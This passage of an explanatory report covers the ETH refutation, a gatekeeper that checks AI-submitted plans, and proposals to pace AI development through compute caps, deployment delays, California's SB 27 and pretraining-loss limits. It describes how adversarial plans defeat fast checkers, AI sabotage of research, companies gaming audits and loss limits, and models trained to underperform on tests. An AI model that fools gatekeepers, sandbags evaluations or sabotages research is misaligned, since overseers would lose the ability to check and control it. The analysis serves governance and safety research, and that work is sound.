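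Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is at most

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant K. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent is smaller than cn for any c. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is less than a third of the 50 million tokens AISI allowed for a single hacking attempt.

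Every lower bound that assumed ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, has lost that support. One such result was that the obvious way to find k mutual friends in a network is essentially the best possible. Another was that finding two vectors at right angles in a long list requires comparing every pair. These conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need different arguments. The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP. For example, it doesn't give a faster way to solve the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

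The refutation has no effect on computers people can build. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than would fit in any computer. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

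A safety case that relied on ETH would therefore lose its proof, although the attack it was meant to rule out would be no easier. Conversely, a lower bound can remain true for very large inputs while someone finds a fast method for every input of practical size. In either case, the theorem describes how the required resources grow with input size, while a safety case needs a number for the resources required to attack one particular system.

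*OpenAI Math Collection* also includes a September 2026 computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This proof confirms many results about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. The hierarchy theorems and Williams's result never depended on a conjecture, so the disproof of other conjectures does not affect them.

### Checking a plan under a time limit

A resource limit can also make a system easier to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI that submits programs, called plans, to a gatekeeper, which reads each plan's code and decides whether it may run. A plan must never perform a specific forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

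Without a time limit, the gatekeeper can confirm that a plan will open the safe by running it until it does, but no method can identify every plan that never will. For example, a plan could test the even numbers from 4 upward and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. That plan is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. If plans stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can always find out whether a plan opens the safe by running it for T steps in a sandbox.

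In general, the gatekeeper can't do much better than that. For any gatekeeper that always gives a verdict, someone can write a plan that

1. runs the gatekeeper's own procedure on the plan's code, with the limit T;
2. opens the safe if the verdict is "safe";
3. does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe".

If the verdict arrives before the limit, it is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take at least about T/c steps on this plan, where c is a constant that depends on the gatekeeper and on how efficiently one program can run another. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same argument. The plan can be very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

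A memory limit makes safety decidable too, but the check can take far more computation. A plan with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it is repeating earlier states and never will open it. A gatekeeper that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of these plans, and about as much memory as the plans themselves. Even a Commodore 64 has far too many states to check one by one, and the lower bound on steps implies that no cleverer method would be practical for every program either.

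These results also describe worst cases, but here the worst case is bad for the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each for only 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Quick checks therefore work well on programs that nobody designed to fool them. Another test gave each of eight gatekeepers plans written specifically to defeat it. Only the gatekeeper that ran each plan for the full time limit was always right, and even running plans for half the limit failed every time. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper could write such plans if it knew how the gatekeeper worked.

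A gatekeeper can be fast if it is allowed to refuse plans it can't quickly prove safe. Linux checks small programs this way before running them inside the core of the operating system, and it rejects some safe ones as a result. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny machines, the simplest rule admitted only machines that didn't contain the forbidden operation. It admitted 72 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47 percent of those with five.

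The alternative is to keep T small enough to run every plan in full before allowing it. At 10 billion steps a second, a plan limited to 10^10 steps takes at most one second to check. This works only if the sandbox responds to the plan just as the real world would, and if the gatekeeper can recognize the behavior it is meant to block. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a single specified event, so a plan that persuades someone else to open the safe would pass.

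## Limits proposed for developers: compute shares, deployment delays and training loss

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to a program, a model or a group of agents. In the second half of 2026, researchers and company executives proposed limits on how fast companies may make their models more capable. They call this pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of capability.

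Unlike a pause, pacing means choosing a speed, which Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes as faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they would be overwhelmed. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

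A limit can slow AI development even if it is too weak to support a safety case. The safety case relies on premise 3, which requires that no other resource can ever make up for the limited one. To cause a delay, a limit only has to take time to offset. If developers need a year to offset a cap with other resources, the cap delays them by a year, even though it doesn't limit capabilities permanently.

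### Capping the share of compute spent on research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of its compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. They illustrate it with a company that cuts this share to 20 percent:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
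| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top row includes customer traffic that the company reuses for training.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more durable agreement, such as Plan A.

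A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Reducing the share of compute used for research from 66 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute does, it regains its old amount of research compute after about 13 months. It then stays about 13 months behind where it would have been. The calculation includes only compute, but it shows why a cap on a share can delay research without stopping its growth.

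The cap counts the compute used to run research agents as well as experiments, so a company can't have more of both. A limit on experiments alone might achieve little if AI agents could make up for the shortage by thinking harder about each one, and estimates of how well research labor replaces compute disagree widely. Under the cap, a company can still hire more people, and each new model gets more research done with the same compute.

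### How a company would disclose its compute

Nobody can enforce a share without knowing how a company uses its chips. The proposal therefore starts with verified compute allocation disclosures, which have four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job points to its code and data and to any agents it started. The entry for a customer's request records whether the output feeds into training.
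2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and people, and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random so that larger projects are more likely to come up.
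4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to start by including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. As soon as possible, they want the reports moved to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial filings.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are training more capable models, experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running models internally to support any of these. They admit they can't draw a crisp line, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside it.

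The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, has also suggested a way to avoid much of the sorting. A company would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, and would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. But it might also keep its best methods out of the safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make that research less relevant. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

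*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research instead delays them, which gives safety research more time before each one but makes customers wait longer for better models.

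In one version of the model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces that to 51 percent, and the best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This is nearly the opposite of the table above, where customers receive most of the freed compute. But Gan's result depends on assumptions about how much safety research reduces the danger, and the regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed. The result is a reason to test both customers and capability research as sources of compute, but it is weak evidence against slowing capability research.

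### Ways around the cap

A cap on research compute gives companies a motive to move research into whatever the auditors don't count, most simply by labeling capabilities research as something else. The random sample makes large-scale mislabeling risky. If a fifth of the compute that a company classed as non-capabilities research were mislabeled, the chance that a sample of 30 projects would include none of it would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1 percent. An auditor would still have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

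A company could also use compute that belongs to someone else. An outside company could generate training data or run reinforcement learning attempts and send back the results. The outside company would be a customer on paper, so its work would count toward the share that the rules encourage. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Lifland adds that a company could have its publicly released models, or a competitor's, do AI research and then use the results. It could also hide some of its chips.

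A company that sees a cap coming can stockpile training data before the cap starts. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently even under the strictest version of the cap, in which all compute goes to customers.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If this means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or 1.4 times the research compute the cap allows. At fourfold annual growth, that would be worth about three months of progress. Executives may also lie, or employees may conspire without their knowledge, but Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to want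 to check them.

### Delaying the use of new models in research

A regulator could limit the quality of the AI used for AI research instead of limiting the compute. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. A company could still sell access to its newest model during that time, so the public would get each model before the company's own researchers. The delay would also postpone the point when an AI could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

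If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles two and a half times during a nine-month delay, so the newest model can complete tasks nearly six times as long as the model its developer may use for research. If progress slows, the gap narrows and the delay holds developers back less. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development therefore has little reason to oppose the delay.

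In the AI Futures Project's modeling, a deployment delay allows faster progress than compute shares do at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher ones. With a constant compute share, most of the extra time comes early, but the AI Futures Project would rather have it late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research.

The delay and the cap each restrict a way of getting around the other. With only a delay, a company could compensate for using an older model by running many more copies of it or letting it work longer on each problem, because extra run-time compute often makes up for part of the difference between models. With only a cap, the company could compensate for having less compute by using its newest model for all the research the cap allows.

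elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also favor combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay has longer-term benefits. If only one is possible, they consider the cap similarly good or slightly better, but close enough that they would support whichever is more feasible. These are the forum names of Lifland and Dean, who had already proposed the cap, and they say they may well change their minds.

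The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger takes the opposite view and would rather block companies from using new models internally than reallocate their compute. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments determine what a company may do, while they compare the two policies in isolation. The disagreement is therefore partly about the surrounding rules. For instance, a company that catches a model trying to sabotage its research needs to stop using that model, which a smaller compute budget wouldn't achieve.

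Lifland argues that a delay is no easier to enforce than a cap, because an auditor has to do more than check which model is running. The auditor has to know that no internal job uses a restricted model, which requires an account of all the company's chips. The auditor also has to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs and make sure that research done by a released model doesn't get back to the company. A delay therefore needs much the same disclosures as a cap.

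### California's SB 27

In early December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, in the California legislature. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the percentage of compute a developer may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The developer also couldn't use a new model to automate such research for a set period after the last change to the model's weights. Both limits would take effect on April 1, 2027, if the bill becomes law.

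During that period the developer could still train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. The period starts at the last change to the weights, so any further training restarts it. A developer that updates its model every month would have to set aside a fixed copy and wait for that copy to become old enough.

The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. At the price used earlier, a run of that size costs about $14 million, so smaller companies are exempt mainly because of the spending test. The spending test also makes it harder for companies to escape the bill by improving their algorithms. A company that learns to train strong models with little compute falls below a FLOP threshold, but it remains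 covered if it spends the savings on more research.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they aren't neutral.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers track pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training models to predict text. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes down. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief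 scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Between GPT-3.5 and those later models, perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would represent the same uncertainty, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. These losses are lower than those in the earlier scaling law partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

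Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

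Limiting loss has a clear advantage over limiting training compute, because developers can't get around the limit during pretraining by substituting better data or methods for chips. A fixed compute threshold allows better models each year as algorithms improve, but a model with a given loss predicts the test text equally well however it was trained. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this case on X, speaking personally. The employee wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency account for much of the recent acceleration. The statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP supports the same point.

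### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the trend in Anthropic's own loss and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. The strongest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models by loss and by their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

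| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other models but scored 12 points below o3. It gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a 0.028 drop in loss. o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o, mostly through reinforcement learning, with almost no drop in loss. Anthropic saw a smaller effect in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

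A limit on training loss could miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's models show. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. If the industry had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2.

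Ivanov measured the same effect across companies in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

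If this applies to the leading closed models, a perfectly enforced loss limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that it may not apply, particularly if a limit leaves later training and run-time compute as the only ways to improve. Companies would then have a strong incentive to shift the compute they save on pretraining to those uses. On the other hand, developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit on all developers would make such models scarcer.

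### Moving effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits a flawed score. Carey's simulated agent, for example, learned to fall over. A limit on loss could therefore slow capability growth but make new models harder to trust.

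It is unclear how far reinforcement learning could go without better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still smarter systems while obeying the limit. The same uncertainty affects premise 3, because a loss limit caps capabilities only if later training eventually stops producing improvements. Otherwise, it only changes how developers increase capabilities.

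While a limit is in force, companies can also keep looking for better pretraining methods and save them for a large run after it ends. Lorica notes that Anthropic raises this problem too. If methods improve tenfold during a year under the limit, the first run afterward can have ten times the effective compute. A competitor or foreign government could also steal the unused methods and apply them at once.

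Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang and acknowledge that their preferred policies create one too. A company under a research cap can suddenly move its compute back into research, and a company under a deployment delay already has a better, unreleased model. They still think a loss limit would be good, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would much prefer to combine the loss limit with a limit on research into pretraining methods, which requires checking how companies use their compute.

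### Comparing and gaming the scores

At present, one company's loss can't be compared with another's. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, so, according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare only the slopes of their loss curves. Tokenization also affects loss. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

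Two models can predict a passage equally well but have different average losses per token because they divide the text differently. If both have a total loss of 9,000, a model that divides the passage into 10,000 tokens averages 0.90, while one that uses 12,000 averages 0.75 and seems far closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard. Ivanov made a similar correction. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set, though every company would have to keep that text out of its training data.

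Deliberate gaming is a more serious problem. A limit on training loss forbids models that predict text too well, so a company would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

A less extreme trick would be enough. A developer could test a version of its model that picks a random token one time in ten, regardless of the text. The probability of each correct token would fall by up to 10 percent, so the loss would rise by up to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. That is nearly four times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the developer could remove the random choices after the test without losing any capability.

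A competent auditor would catch both tricks by reading the code. Other tricks would be harder to judge because a company might have honest reasons for them. It could train its model to predict several tokens at once, change how it divides text, or use data that worsens predictions in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Davidmanheim still considers the loss of a pretrained model harder to game than most other measures.

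### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan would use several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, while OpenAI's essays don't name an outside verifier.

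These measures count gains from any source. A model that improves through reinforcement learning, better tools or longer reasoning gets a higher capability score even if its loss stays the same. The measure of research speed would also reflect progress a company makes without releasing a new model, which a limit on individual models would not cover.

But such scores are less stable than loss, because they depend on the resources an evaluator allows and the tests soon become too easy. Developers could also train models to do badly on the tests, just as they could inflate the loss. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model on the tested tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and by having AI review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both checks would require access to the company's internal models and records.
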